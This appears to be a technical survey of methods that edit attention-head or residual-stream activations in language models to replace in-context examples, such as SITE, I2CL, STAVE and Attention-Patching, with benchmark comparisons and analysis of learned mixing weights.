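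Woo and colleagues found a much bigger loss from a constant edit. Their method, Attention-Patching, records a layer's head outputs without examples and measures how much adding examples changes the layer's attention output. It then fits a linear regression, with a constant term, to predict that change from the recorded outputs. A blend with a fixed t is a special case, since its change, α(t − o), is a constant αt minus a multiple of o. The method fits the layers in order with the earlier patches active, so each patch is fitted to inputs like those it will receive in use. Because the correction is linear, it can be merged into the output projection, which changes the weights but adds no computation at run time.

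On 12 classification benchmarks, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 73.5% without examples and 78.6% with them. The full patch reached 80.7%, and its input-dependent part alone reached 80.6%. A fixed shift equal to the average change scored 72.8%, slightly worse than no edit.

The studies used different models and tasks, and they also held different things constant. Jiang and colleagues fixed only the weight, α, and trained the vector to go with it, while Woo and colleagues fixed the whole edit, which they obtained by averaging. Most likely, a constant α does little harm when the vector is trained to suit it, and fixing the direction of the edit as well does more.

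### A strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how strongly a prompt acts on each token. They gave a model an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, and let it write a response. They then ran the model on the same response with and without the instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was close to zero at some tokens, but tended to be large at sentence markers and at points where the response could have turned more or less sycophantic. These measurements cover the residual stream and the accumulated effect of many heads, so they don't reveal any single head's α, but they show that the prompt's effect, like α, depends on the token.

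Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models imitate the pattern by calculating a strength from the activation itself:

o + s · max(0, w · o + b) · v

Training determines the vectors w and v and the number b, while s sets the overall strength. If w · o + b is negative, the token gets no edit. One version of the training minimises the squared difference between the edited activations and those the prompt produced. Another maximises the probability of the prompted response. For the tests of personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte kept only responses that were coherent and displayed the trait, so the edit imitates successful prompting.

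The table gives scores out of 100 for how strongly responses displayed a trait, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. All the edits use the squared-difference training. Stronger edits make text less coherent, so each edit's strength is chosen to match the coherence of prompting.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
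| Strength per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength per token, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength of the edit helped a great deal when only one layer was edited, but made little difference when every layer was. Heyman and Vandeputte offer an explanation based on measurements of Llama 3.2 3B. A constant edit to one layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted activations than unedited ones were, but brought later layers' activations closer. Later layers apparently redistribute the uniform edit to the tokens where it matters, which may also be why Jiang and colleagues lost so little by using constant weights in every layer.

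On AxBench, a benchmark that tests 500 concepts per model, the every-layer PSR scored 0.871 out of 2 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting. On Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 1.120 and 1.075. Prompting remained stronger on some formatting instructions. On Gemma 2 9B, the best PSR model followed 71.9% of them, compared with 85.7% for prompting, although PSR was slightly ahead on two of the four models tested. Some of these instructions include details, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for "use sections" cannot specify. Combining the two methods worked best, with a prompt plus a single-layer PSR reaching 93.1% on Gemma 2 9B.

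### Replacing an added token with an edit

The identity also shows how editing an existing token could have the same effect as adding a new one. Suppose the last token of a prompt has an exponentiated score of 3 and a value of (1, 3), and a new token would have a score of 1 and a value of (5, −1). Together they add 4 to the total and contribute 3 × (1, 3) + 1 × (5, −1) = (8, 8) to the weighted sum. A single token with a score of 4 and a value of (2, 2) contributes the same, and its value is a blend of the other two values with α = 0.25.

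*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that a suitable steering vector can make this change. The vector has to set the token's score and value separately, so the proof requires a direction that changes the score without changing the value. The match is exact for one query at a time, but it still holds when the query changes along most directions. If queries have 128 numbers, at least 126 independent directions leave the match exact. Outside that set, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from it.

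Like the identity, the proof covers only one head in one layer with fixed inputs. A vector in the residual stream has to work for every head in the layer at once, and an exact solution may not exist. When Zhu and Zhu fitted vectors on OLMo 3 7B, the error usually grew as they added prompt tokens or steered more positions. Vectors fitted to imitate a safety prompt pointed only partly in the same direction as an ordinary difference of averages.

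A second result compares edits of one token with edits of many. Adding sv to several tokens changes each of their values by the same amount, and the head counts each change in proportion to that token's attention. If the attention weights stay the same, an edit to one token has the same effect at strength

s × (total attention on all the steered tokens) / (attention on the one token)

Suppose three tokens have exponentiated scores of 2, 1 and 1, and an edit steers all of them at strength 0.1. Steering only the first token requires a strength of 0.2 for the same effect, and steering only one of the others requires 0.4. Steering usually changes the attention weights too, and Zhu and Zhu show that the resulting error is bounded by a multiple of how much v changes the scores. On 100 harmful requests, they compared steering 128 tokens at strength 0.1 with steering one token. Of the strengths they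 tried for the single token, the predicted one gave the smallest average difference in attention output.

The formula has limited use for choosing a strength because the attention weights, and therefore the matching strength, change with each new token. A perfect match may also reproduce any harm done by steering all the tokens. For their main experiments, Zhu and Zhu instead tried four widely spaced strengths and picked the one with the most control among those that kept at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score.

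These experiments test prefix steering, which edits only the final prompt token and sometimes the next few. The four models had between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and giving the final answer to a maths problem either in a box or in plain text. Editing one or five tokens often kept most of the control that came from steering the whole response, and reduced accuracy less on knowledge or maths questions. Steering every token gave more control in some cases. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering was better at producing refusals and plain-text answers.

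The formatting results are the most informative because the answer comes at the end of the reasoning, long after the edit stops. They support Park and colleagues' choice to edit only the last prompt token. But the experiments don't show whether the effect persists because of the edited token's stored keys and values, the text the model wrote under the edit's influence, or both.

### Replacing the examples with two vectors

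In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) start from the fact that added tokens leave the ratios between a head's attention weights on the original tokens unchanged within a layer. In a question about a picture, for example, added tokens cannot shift a head's attention from the question to the image within that layer. Real examples can do so indirectly, by changing the inputs of later layers. Ding and colleagues make similar shifts possible by editing the original tokens' embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. This changes the tokens' queries and keys, and every layer processes the result.

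Their method, STAVE, adds vectors to the activations rather than blending them. It adds a readout vector to the final prompt token and the words that introduce the answer, and a context vector to nearly everything else, including the question and the image. Each vector is divided by the square root of the number of tokens that receive it, so a longer prompt does not get a larger total edit. With 100 context tokens, for example, each one gets a tenth of the context vector. Training uses correct answers, along with prompts with and without examples, and leaves the model's weights frozen.

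A single vector for all tokens works much worse than two. In one model, the final token and answer words accounted for 76% of the training gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a change, but they would have received less than 2% of a shared edit. The two groups also needed nearly unrelated directions. Ding and colleagues split their text experiments into thirds by how well these directions agreed. Two vectors beat one by 27.5 points in the third with the most agreement and by 43.7 points in the third with the least.

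Tests of the separate vectors suggest that they have different roles. On image questions, the readout vector made the model produce an answer, and most of its effect on the final token was the same for every prompt. The context vector's effect became specific to each prompt from the middle layers onwards. The effects of a fixed edit can therefore vary with the query if enough layers follow it.

On the 18 text tasks from Hendel and colleagues, STAVE averaged 91.5% over five models, compared with 12.5% without examples and 90.8% with 15 examples in the prompt. On VQAv2, Idefics2 scored 73.4% with STAVE and 67.6% at best with examples. The edit is about 8,000 numbers and adds no measurable delay. The first token took 98 milliseconds, the same as without examples, compared with almost 6 seconds with 32 examples.

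The accuracy comparison with prompting favours STAVE, which trained on up to 256 labelled questions per text task and 1,000 per image task. It shows that two vectors can store the information a model needs for these tasks, but not that they use the same examples better than prompting does. Park and colleagues' SITE, which learns constant mixing weights, is a closer competitor, averaging 91.0% on the text tasks, half a point below STAVE.

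## What happens when a mixing weight is learned for every attention head?

When gradient descent learns a mixing weight for every attention head, a model given no examples can do better than the same model with ten examples in its prompt. Most of the learned weights end up close to 0 or 1, and rounding them to those values lowers accuracy by only about one point. Training therefore mainly finds which heads to overwrite. Partial blending adds little to the final result, although it may help training find those heads.

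Most of the evidence comes from SITE, Park and colleagues' method for blending task embeddings into head outputs. *Soft Injection of Task Embeddings Outperforms Prompt-Based In-Context Learning* (Park and Rhee, 2025) described an early version, first posted in July 2025. The final version added benchmarks and comparisons with other methods.

### How SITE learns the weights

SITE starts from one task embedding per head, averaged over 50 prompts with ten examples each. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so it needs 1,024 mixing weights. Each weight comes from an unrestricted number θ, which the sigmoid function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

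α = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Every θ starts at 0, so every α starts at 0.5. Training then repeats the following steps 400 times:

1. Take one question from the task's training set and run the model on it without any examples.
2. At the last token of the prompt, change each head's output from o to (1−α)o + αt. The edits in one layer affect the outputs that heads compute in later layers.
3. Calculate the loss, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability.
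4. Adjust every θ to reduce the loss, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

Every 50 steps, SITE measures the loss on up to 100 held-out questions, and it keeps the mixing weights with the lowest loss. On a new question, it applies the blend once, at the last prompt token. The embeddings and mixing weights for a task take up 0.5 megabytes.

The adjustment in step 4 follows from the formula for the blend. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the blended output, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Since the blend equals o + α(t − o), the gradient for θ is

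α(1−α) × g · (t − o)

With o = (3, 1) and t = (1, 4) as before, and g = (0.2, −0.4), t − o is (−2, 3), and its dot product with g is −0.4 − 1.2 = −1.6. At α = 0.5, the gradient for θ is 0.25 × −1.6 = −0.4. The gradient is negative, so raising θ reduces the loss, and training therefore moves this head towards its task embedding.

Each head gets its own gradient at every step, a big advantage over the random sets of heads that Multimodal Task Vectors tries. The idea of making the choice of heads continuous comes from DARTS, a method for designing neural networks that replaces a yes-or-no choice between components with adjustable weights.

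Saglam and colleagues had already learned a weight for each head, but used it only to scale what they added. SITE uses a single weight for each head to set both how much of the task embedding to add and how much of the original activation to remove.

### Results on four benchmarks

The main test uses 57 tasks collected by Todd and colleagues. In 29 of them, the model must produce something that isn't in the prompt, such as a French translation. In the other 28, it picks the answer out of the prompt, for example by finding the one animal in a list of objects. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. I2CL adds averaged activations with learned strengths, and LoRA trains small matrices that modify the model's weights.

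| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 9.9 |
| Task vectors | 59.1 |
| Multimodal Task Vectors | 73.2 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 76.8 |
| I2CL | 79.9 |
| LoRA | 86.8 |
| SITE | 90.0 |

Accuracy without examples is so low because the prompt is a bare question, such as a single word, with no instruction. Park and Rhee found that the lead over ten examples ranged from 10.1 to 13.9 points across 12 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The lead also held for five prompt formats.

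The average hides large differences between tasks, though. These are some of the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Ten examples (%) | SITE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Give the letter after a word's first letter | 5.5 | 99.2 |
| Pick the alphabetically first of five words | 21.1 | 89.7 |
| Pick the middle one of five words | 33.5 | 91.4 |
| Translate a word into French | 81.4 | 80.5 |
| Translate a word into German | 76.1 | 68.6 |
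| Name the country of a landmark | 91.1 | 86.7 |
| Answer a commonsense question | 72.4 | 63.5 |

SITE gains most on mechanical tasks that the model can evidently do but fails to pick up from ten examples. It falls behind on several tasks that depend on knowledge of the particular word or question. Overwriting heads could cause this loss, but the experiment does not isolate that cause.

The comparison is also uneven, since SITE learns from labelled training questions as well as from the examples in its 50 prompts. Park and Rhee tested whether more examples would close the gap by putting up to 100 in the prompt. Prompting caught up with SITE on classifying news articles, naming musicians' instruments and finding organisations in a sentence. The extra examples helped little with picking the middle word, the alphabetically last word or a word's last letter. SITE's advantage on those tasks seems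 to come from training on the answers rather than from the number of examples.

The other three benchmarks are harder. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage, using examples designed to fool language models. MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) test knowledge and multi-step reasoning. SITE scored 47.3% on ANLI, 38.8% on MMLU-Pro and 58.0% on BBH. It beat LoRA on ANLI but scored slightly lower on MMLU-Pro and BBH. Park and colleagues say reasoning is where SITE most needs to improve. LoRA might have scored higher with other settings. The team applied it only to the matrices that produce queries and keys, and used a low learning rate because higher ones sometimes made training unstable.

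SITE reaches these scores by training 1,024 numbers, compared with about 3.4 million for LoRA, but this saves little time. On the news task, preparing SITE took 5.3 minutes on one graphics processor, including recording the embeddings, and training LoRA took 6.2 minutes. Answering 1,000 questions took 16 to 17 minutes with either method.

The time saving over prompting is larger. Park and Rhee measured 172 minutes for SITE to answer 10,000 questions, including preparation, and 248 minutes for prompting with ten examples per question. At those rates, SITE makes up for its preparation time after roughly 650 questions. Multimodal Task Vectors took 329 minutes for the 10,000 questions, but mostly because of an inefficient loop in its published code.

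### Rounding the weights to 0 or 1

For each task, about 80–90% of the learned weights are very close to 0 or 1. Park and Rhee tested whether the rest matter by rounding every weight at 0.5, so that each head either keeps its own output or loses it entirely. Average accuracy on the 57 tasks fell from 90.0% to 88.9%.

Park and colleagues extended this test to all four benchmarks and added a control, which overwrites only the heads with low weights:

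| Edit | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.1 |
| Learned weights | 58.5 |
| Full replacement of heads with α above 0.5 | 57.3 |
| Full replacement of the other heads | 6.2 |

Full replacement of the high-weight heads keeps 46.2 of the 47.4 points that SITE gains, or about 97%. Fully replacing the remaining heads makes the model worse than no edit, even though their task embeddings come from the same prompts. The damage might partly reflect the number of heads overwritten, since the two groups may differ in size, but the contrast is too large for blending to be the main source of the gain.

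The rounded version of SITE makes the same kind of edit as Multimodal Task Vectors, but it scored 88.9% on the 57 tasks, compared with 73.2% for Multimodal Task Vectors. Most of this gap probably comes from SITE's better search for attention heads.

The rounding test cannot rule out that blending helped during training, however, because the search used partial blends. When every α is 0.5, each head still passes on half of its original output, and the model already does much better than with no edit, so training can improve the weights gradually from there. If training started by fully replacing every head's output, the model might produce nothing useful, and the gradients would then be a poor guide to which heads to restore. Training a version whose weights can only be 0 or 1 would show how much the partial blends contribute.

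Rounding may also overstate how much the intermediate weights matter. Training tuned all 1,024 weights to work together, and rounding then changed 10–20% of them noticeably without adjusting the rest. A short round of retraining might recover some of the lost point.

### Why the weights go to the extremes

Park and Rhee suggest that the weights end up near 0 and 1 partly because each head does clearly better with either its own output or the task embedding, and partly because of the shape of the sigmoid. But the training settings could produce a similar pattern even for heads that hardly matter.

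SITE uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. The weight of a head with a tiny effect on the loss can therefore change as fast as that of a head with a large effect, provided its gradient keeps the same sign. The learning rate is 0.2, so a full-sized step changes θ by about 0.2, and fifteen such steps in one direction take θ from 0 to 3 and α from 0.5 to 0.95. The steps shrink as α approaches 1, because the gradient contains the factor α(1−α), but 400 steps are still more than enough for α to get close to 1.

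A weight near 1 is weak evidence that a head needs the task embedding, because random gradients could also move it there. Each step uses a single question, which makes the gradients noisy. If 400 steps of 0.2 went up or down at random, θ would typically end about 0.2 × √400 = 4 from where it started, which corresponds to an α of 0.02 or 0.98. The shrinking steps would reduce this drift, but even a θ of 2 gives an α of 0.88. Nothing in the training pulls the weights of unimportant heads back to 0.5 or towards 0.

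In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell these cases apart in a closely related experiment. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, which is a blend where t is the zero vector and α is 1 minus the gate. They trained the gates on a task, then continued training in two separate runs, one with a slight push towards 1 and the other with a slight push towards 0. A head helps with the task if its gate stays high in both runs, interferes if its gate stays low in both, and is irrelevant if its gate follows the push.

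In Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about 63–65% of heads came out as mostly irrelevant to syntax and common-sense tasks, compared with 39% for mathematics. The results changed with the random seed. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one of ten runs. But in most of the models, fewer than 5% of heads helped in every run on syntax and common-sense tasks.

Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sets of heads that are each enough for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. They suppressed heads on ordinary prompts and inserted no task embeddings, so the percentages may not carry over to SITE. But if the same redundancy exists there, a single training run finds just one of several workable sets of heads.

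### Do the embeddings or the weights carry the task?

The mixing weights were meant to determine where the task embeddings go, but they can also store information about the task. Training adjusts them to produce correct answers, and 1,024 weights can store a lot about a simple task even if the vectors they scale contain nothing useful.

Park and colleagues tested this by replacing the task embeddings with random vectors and training the weights as usual. Park and Rhee ran roughly the opposite experiment, in which every task kept its own embeddings but all 57 tasks shared one set of weights. They trained the shared weights for 1,000 steps, with a randomly chosen task at each step. Together with the standard results for Llama 3.1 8B, the experiments separate the two sources of task information:

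| Embeddings | Mixing weights | Accuracy on the 57 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.9 |
| From the task's examples | Shared by all tasks | 75.3 |
| Random | Trained for the task | 82.9 |
| From the task's examples | Trained for the task | 90.0 |

Either the task embeddings or the learned weights alone are enough for most of the gain. When tasks share the same weights, so that only the embeddings contain task information, accuracy comes close to that of ten examples in the prompt. The model does better than with ten examples when random vectors replace the embeddings and only the weights contain task information. Over all four benchmarks, random vectors averaged 52.1%, compared with 58.5% for real task embeddings and 11.1% for no edit.

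Park and colleagues compare the random-vector version to fine-tuning methods that adjust only a model's bias terms, the constants it adds at each layer. The comparison fits the αt part of the blend, but the edit also multiplies the original output, o, by 1−α. Some of the gain may therefore come from turning down heads that interfere, as in the gating experiment. Adding αt without scaling down o would separate the two effects.

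Good embeddings also need less data than the standard recipe uses. A single prompt with ten examples gave 88.7%, only 1.3 points less than the average over 50 prompts, and for most tasks two examples per prompt were enough. The main exception was picking the alphabetically last of five words, where more examples kept helping.

However, placement does not always matter more than content. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares two ways of choosing heads and two ways of building a function vector in Gemma 2 2B. Todd and colleagues' test chose heads mostly in layers 12 to 15, while the other method chose heads in layers 6 to 9. Neither set of heads was consistently better.

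On the antonym task, Todd and colleagues' heads gave an accuracy of 0.57 with a plain sum of averages. Building the vector from deviations instead of raw averages, with the same heads, raised accuracy to 0.82. The same kind of vector with the other method's heads gave 0.76, so the vector made more difference than the heads on this task. The experiment trained no mixing weights, so the injected function vector had to supply all the task information.

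### Using another task's heads

If the weights contain information about a task, they should work badly on a different one. Park and Rhee tested this by giving the model a question and task embeddings from the same task, but mixing weights from another.

The weights transferred well between similar tasks. The weights learned for translation into French gave 71.4% accuracy on translation into German, slightly above the 69.3% from the weights learned for German. Translation into Spanish was also slightly more accurate with the French weights than with its own. The weights learned for naming a person's occupation gave only 3.4% accuracy on translation into German.

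The model often scored lowest with weights trained on a task with the opposite goal. In picking the only adjective from a list that also contained four verbs, it scored 98.1% with weights trained for that task, but 1.4% with weights trained to pick the verb from a list of adjectives. In finding the alphabetically last of five words, it scored 0% with weights trained to find the first.

Picking a word at random would give 20% accuracy on either task, so these scores suggest that the model was following the goal of the borrowed weights and ignoring the embeddings. Accuracy alone cannot confirm this, because the model might have given an answer that was not in the list. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment, fully replacing the high-weight heads, and found the same general pattern in Qwen3 32B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 70B.

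One of these transfers also shows that the training can miss a much better set of heads. On picking the alphabetically first of three words, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.9% with the heads chosen for that task and 86.7% with the heads chosen for the five-word version. The same swap raised Mixtral's score from 47.1% to 76.7%. In both cases the better solution was available to the training, but gradient descent did not reach it. Training several times from different starting points might therefore raise some of SITE's scores.

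Accuracy also depends on where the edited heads are in the model. When Park and colleagues allowed edits in only one third of the layers, accuracy on the 57 tasks was 81.5% for the first third, 84.9% for the middle third and 44.4% for the last. The edit needs enough layers after it, as does Hendel and colleagues' replacement of the residual stream.

### Results from another team

SITE's lead over prompting mostly disappeared when Woo and colleagues used it as a baseline for Attention-Patching. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, on their 12 classification benchmarks:

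| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen3.5 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 73.5 | 82.2 | 61.0 |
| I2CL | 74.6 | 82.7 | 64.9 |
| LoRA | 77.1 | 86.9 | 62.8 |
| SITE | 77.9 | 85.1 | 69.4 |
| Examples in the prompt | 78.6 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| Attention-Patching | 80.7 | 87.3 | 70.4 |

SITE still scored 3 to 8 points higher than the unedited model, but it beat prompting only on the smallest model. Without examples, these models do much better on these benchmarks than Llama 3.1 8B did on the 57 tasks, so a task embedding has less room to improve their scores. The benchmarks also lack the letter and list-position tasks that produced SITE's largest gains.

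Even SITE's lead over prompting on Qwen is doubtful, because it depends on MRPC, a benchmark for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. SITE scored exactly 68.4% on MRPC in all five runs, on both Qwen and Llama, while another method scored exactly 31.6% in all its runs on Llama. Those two numbers add up to 100, so SITE most likely gave the same answer to every question. Prompting scored only 42.7% on MRPC with Qwen. Without MRPC, prompting beats SITE on Qwen by a little over a point.

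Results on some of the other benchmarks varied widely between runs. On Qwen, the standard deviation of SITE's accuracy was about 14 points on both TREC, which tests whether a model can classify questions by type, and CB, a small set of questions about whether one statement follows from another. This fits the evidence that training sometimes selects a poor set of heads.

Woo and colleagues also tested longer answers. The table shows Llama 3.2 3B's results on school maths problems (GSM8K), Korean translation, news summaries and CommonGen, where the model writes a sentence from given words. The maths column gives accuracy, and the others give standard scores for text quality. Every row except the first shows averages over five amounts of example text.

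| Method | Maths | Korean translation | Summaries | CommonGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.4 | 47.3 | 16.8 | 45.8 |
| SITE | 69.4 | 57.1 | 16.9 | 49.2 |
| Attention-Patching | 70.3 | 76.5 | 22.8 | 55.9 |
| Examples in the prompt | 70.3 | 79.1 | 24.9 | 56.6 |

SITE nearly matched prompting on maths but had almost no effect on summaries. On Gemma 2 27B, it did not help even on maths, scoring about 79%, compared with 80% for the unedited model and 88% for prompting. One likely reason for the weak results on longer text is that SITE edits a single token, while Attention-Patching changes the model's weights and so affects every token of the answer.

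These comparisons come from a team with a rival method, and some of the baselines may have been poorly tuned. LoRA, for example, lowered Gemma's maths accuracy from 79.8% to 58.8%, which suggests its training went wrong. Still, SITE's advantage over prompting appears to depend heavily on the kind of task, and its average over the 57 short tasks does not reliably predict how well SITE would do on longer answers.

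## Should the weight on the original be set separately from the weight on the edit?

Separate weights probably help when one pair of weights covers a layer's whole attention or MLP output, but the evidence is thin. In the only direct comparison, separate weights did best. However, the tied version could also produce any pair of positive weights, so the difference came from negative weights or from how training went, not from tying itself. Changing only the weight on the original can also be a strong edit in a few well-chosen attention heads.

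### What the sum-to-one rule assumes

A more general edit than the blend is

βo + λt

where β is the weight on the original and λ is the weight on the new value. A blend requires both weights to lie between 0 and 1 and to sum to 1. Addition fixes β at 1. The table applies several choices to o = (3, 1) and t = (1, 4):

| Edit | β | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 0.75 | 0.25 | (2.5, 1.75) |
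| Keep the original whole and add | 1 | 0.25 | (3.25, 2) |
| Amplify the original and add | 1.5 | 0.25 | (4.75, 2.5) |
| Subtract the new value | 1 | −0.25 | (2.75, 0) |
| Reverse the original | −1 | 0 | (−3, −1) |

The sum-to-one rule treats o and t as rival values for the same place in the model, so blending an activation with an identical one changes nothing. To see what the rule protects, split o into m + r and t into m + d again, where m is the part that all prompts share, r is specific to the query and d is the change that examples bring about. The edit then gives

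(β + λ)m + βr + λd

If the weights sum to 1, the shared part keeps its normal size, but r has to shrink whenever d grows. Setting the weights separately removes that trade-off, but it can make the shared part, and the whole vector, larger or smaller than in normal operation.

The rule also prevents training from raising both weights at once. Let g again be the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited activation. With free weights, the gradient is g · o for β and g · t for λ. A blend has a single weight, α, whose gradient is g · (t − o). Suppose g = (−0.2, −0.1). Then g · o is −0.7 and g · t is −0.6, so raising either free weight would reduce the loss. But g · (t − o) is 0.1, so training a blend would slightly lower α.

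### Four weights per layer

*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced I2CL, a method with free weights. It runs the model on each worked example separately and records every layer's attention and MLP outputs at the example's last token. It then averages these outputs over the examples to get one attention vector and one MLP vector per layer. The order of the examples makes no difference because each one runs alone.

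On a new question, I2CL replaces the attention output with βo + λt and does the same for the MLP output, with its own β and λ. That makes four weights per layer, or 128 for the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. The edit applies at every token of the question, but t comes from the ends of examples, so it is a poor estimate of what the model should compute in the middle of a film review. This would make the sum-to-one rule hard to justify here. The rule makes more sense for SITE, whose task embeddings come from the same kind of position as the one they edit.

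Every β starts at 1.0 and every λ at 0.1, which keeps the original at full weight and adds a little of the examples' average. Calibration then adjusts the weights over 100 passes through the same examples to make the correct labels more probable. This takes one or two minutes on one GPU. During calibration only, I2CL adds random noise to the residual stream after each attention step and each MLP to keep the weights from overfitting the few examples.

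The main test covered nine text classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews and sorting news by topic. Li, Xu and colleagues used five examples per label, or one per label for a task with 14 labels. They also tried two more restricted formulas. These are the average accuracies for Llama 2 7B:

| Edit | Restriction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, no examples | | 58.1 |
| o + λt | λ above 0 | 63.6 |
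| c × [(1−λ)o + λt] | c above 0 | 71.4 |
| βo + λt | none | 75.1 |
| Examples in the prompt | | 76.4 |

I2CL nearly ties with prompting largely because of one task, Subj, which involves classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Prompting scored 52.6% on it, close to chance, while I2CL scored 73.8%. Without Subj, prompting leads 79.3% to 75.3%.

### Why the comparison does not isolate tying

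The formula in the third row of the table ties the two weights together but then multiplies both by an overall scale, c, which lets them vary independently again. For I2CL's starting weights, 1.0 and 0.1, c is their sum, 1.1, and λ is the new value's share of that sum, 1/11. Any two positive weights can be written this way, so the formula can exclude only pairs with a negative weight.

The gap of 3.7 points between the third and fourth rows must therefore come from negative weights or from the way calibration behaves under each formula. For example, changing c moves both weights at once, which may make a good pair harder to find. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that allowing negative weights and scaling each vector independently both matter, but their experiment supports the first more than the second. A cleaner test would add a true blend with no overall scale and a version of the free formula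 that allows only positive weights.

The larger jump, from 63.6% to 71.4%, is better evidence that β should not be fixed at 1. Both formulas can give the added vector a positive weight, and the main difference is that one can also increase or decrease the weight on the original. That formula also has twice as many trainable weights, which may account for some of the gain.

How the weights are calibrated matters about as much as the formula. When calibrated without noise, I2CL scored 72.2%, almost 3 points lower than with the standard noise level of 0.001. At 0.01, it scored 40.5%, far worse than no edit. The method adds noise twice in every layer, multiplying the noise level by the length of the residual stream and by a random vector whose length is about 64 in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. The noise is therefore about 6% as long as the stream at the standard level and about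 64% as long at the higher one. Weights fitted with that much noise are unlikely to suit a stream without it.

### What the weights learn

The weights I2CL learned for the examples' average fluctuated from layer to layer, and some were negative. Li, Xu and colleagues interpret the negative weights as deleting information. That is only partly right, because subtracting a multiple of a fixed t leaves the differences between inputs unchanged, just as adding one does. Subtracting it may still help by cancelling something that all inputs share, such as a bias towards one label.

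Recording the vectors from examples with random labels made little difference, but calibrating the weights on random labels ruined the method. The link between inputs and labels therefore seems to come mostly from the weights, even though there are only 128 of them. The weights also worked well with vectors from new examples of the same task.

The vectors still matter, since accuracy fell to 34.6% when Li, Xu and colleagues replaced them with random noise. SITE kept most of its gain with random vectors, perhaps because its larger set of weights can store more about the task. The low score also shows that calibration can fail. Setting every λ to 0 and every β to 1 would have restored the unedited model's 58.1%, but training on a few dozen examples did not reach those values.

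Results also depend on where the edit is applied. Editing only attention outputs gave 67.0%, and only MLP outputs 70.3%. Applying the same formula to the whole residual stream gave 56.8%, slightly worse than no edit. There, each layer's β also multiplies everything that earlier layers added. With β = 1.05 in all 32 layers, the model's starting vectors would grow by a factor of 1.05³², or about 4.8, and with β = 0.95 they would shrink to about a fifth. Small errors in the weights therefore build up across layers, which makes the weights hard to train.

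I2CL can also run with the examples still in the prompt. On eight of the tasks, this combination averaged 82.0%, compared with 75.2% for the examples alone and 73.8% for I2CL alone. Much of the edit's benefit probably comes from training on the labels, because an edit that only imitated the examples should add little when they are already in the prompt.

### Separate switches for scaling and adding

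More evidence for separate control comes from Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*. Their method, JoLA, edits head outputs using

(1 + pu) ⊙ o + qw

where u and w are learned vectors, and p and q are learned gates between 0 and 1. The gate p controls scaling and q controls addition. Training penalises open gates, so most heads end up unedited. With 200 training examples per task, JoLA averaged 70.6% on eight commonsense benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 66.6% for LoRA and 53.7% for the unedited model.

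Lai and colleagues compared this design with one that uses a single gate for scaling and addition, on six tasks from their benchmarks. The single gate outperformed the unedited model, but separate gates did better. In another test, addition contributed more than scaling.

Like I2CL's overall scale, the shared gate does not limit which edits are possible. Training could turn scaling off and keep the addition by leaving the gate open and setting u to zero. Separate gates most likely help because the penalty can close one without closing the other, which makes it easier to find a simple edit from few examples.

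### Changing only the weight on the original

Some methods drop t and multiply the original o by a factor β. This can strengthen, weaken or reverse what a component already contributes, but it cannot add a new direction at that point. The learned gates in Nam and colleagues' experiment do this with factors restricted to between 0 and 1.

Stoehr and colleagues call their version activation scaling and learn one factor for each location in the model. That takes 912 numbers for a 19-token prompt in GPT-2-XL, while a separate steering vector at each location would take 1,459,200.

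Both kinds of edit were tested on two artificial tasks. In one, the prompt claims that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital, and the edit has to push the model towards either "Berlin" or "Paris". Training rewards an edit for flipping the answer in both directions, leaving the probabilities of other words alone, and using few non-zero numbers. When the direction is reversed, a factor of 1.4 becomes 0.6.

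Scaling did about as well as steering vectors at flipping answers while limiting side effects on other words. When the goal was to flip answers with a small edit, scaling accounted for about 85% of the best solutions. This advantage is partly due to how edit size was measured. The measure counts every non-negligible number in the edit, and a steering vector has hundreds at each location.

Scaling was weaker on new prompts. The scores below measure how far the model fell short of preferring the intended answer, with 0 as a perfect score. The model is GPT-2 small and the task is the one about capitals:

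| Edit | Training prompts | New prompts | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed factor per location | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| One steering vector per location | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| A factor calculated from the activation | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

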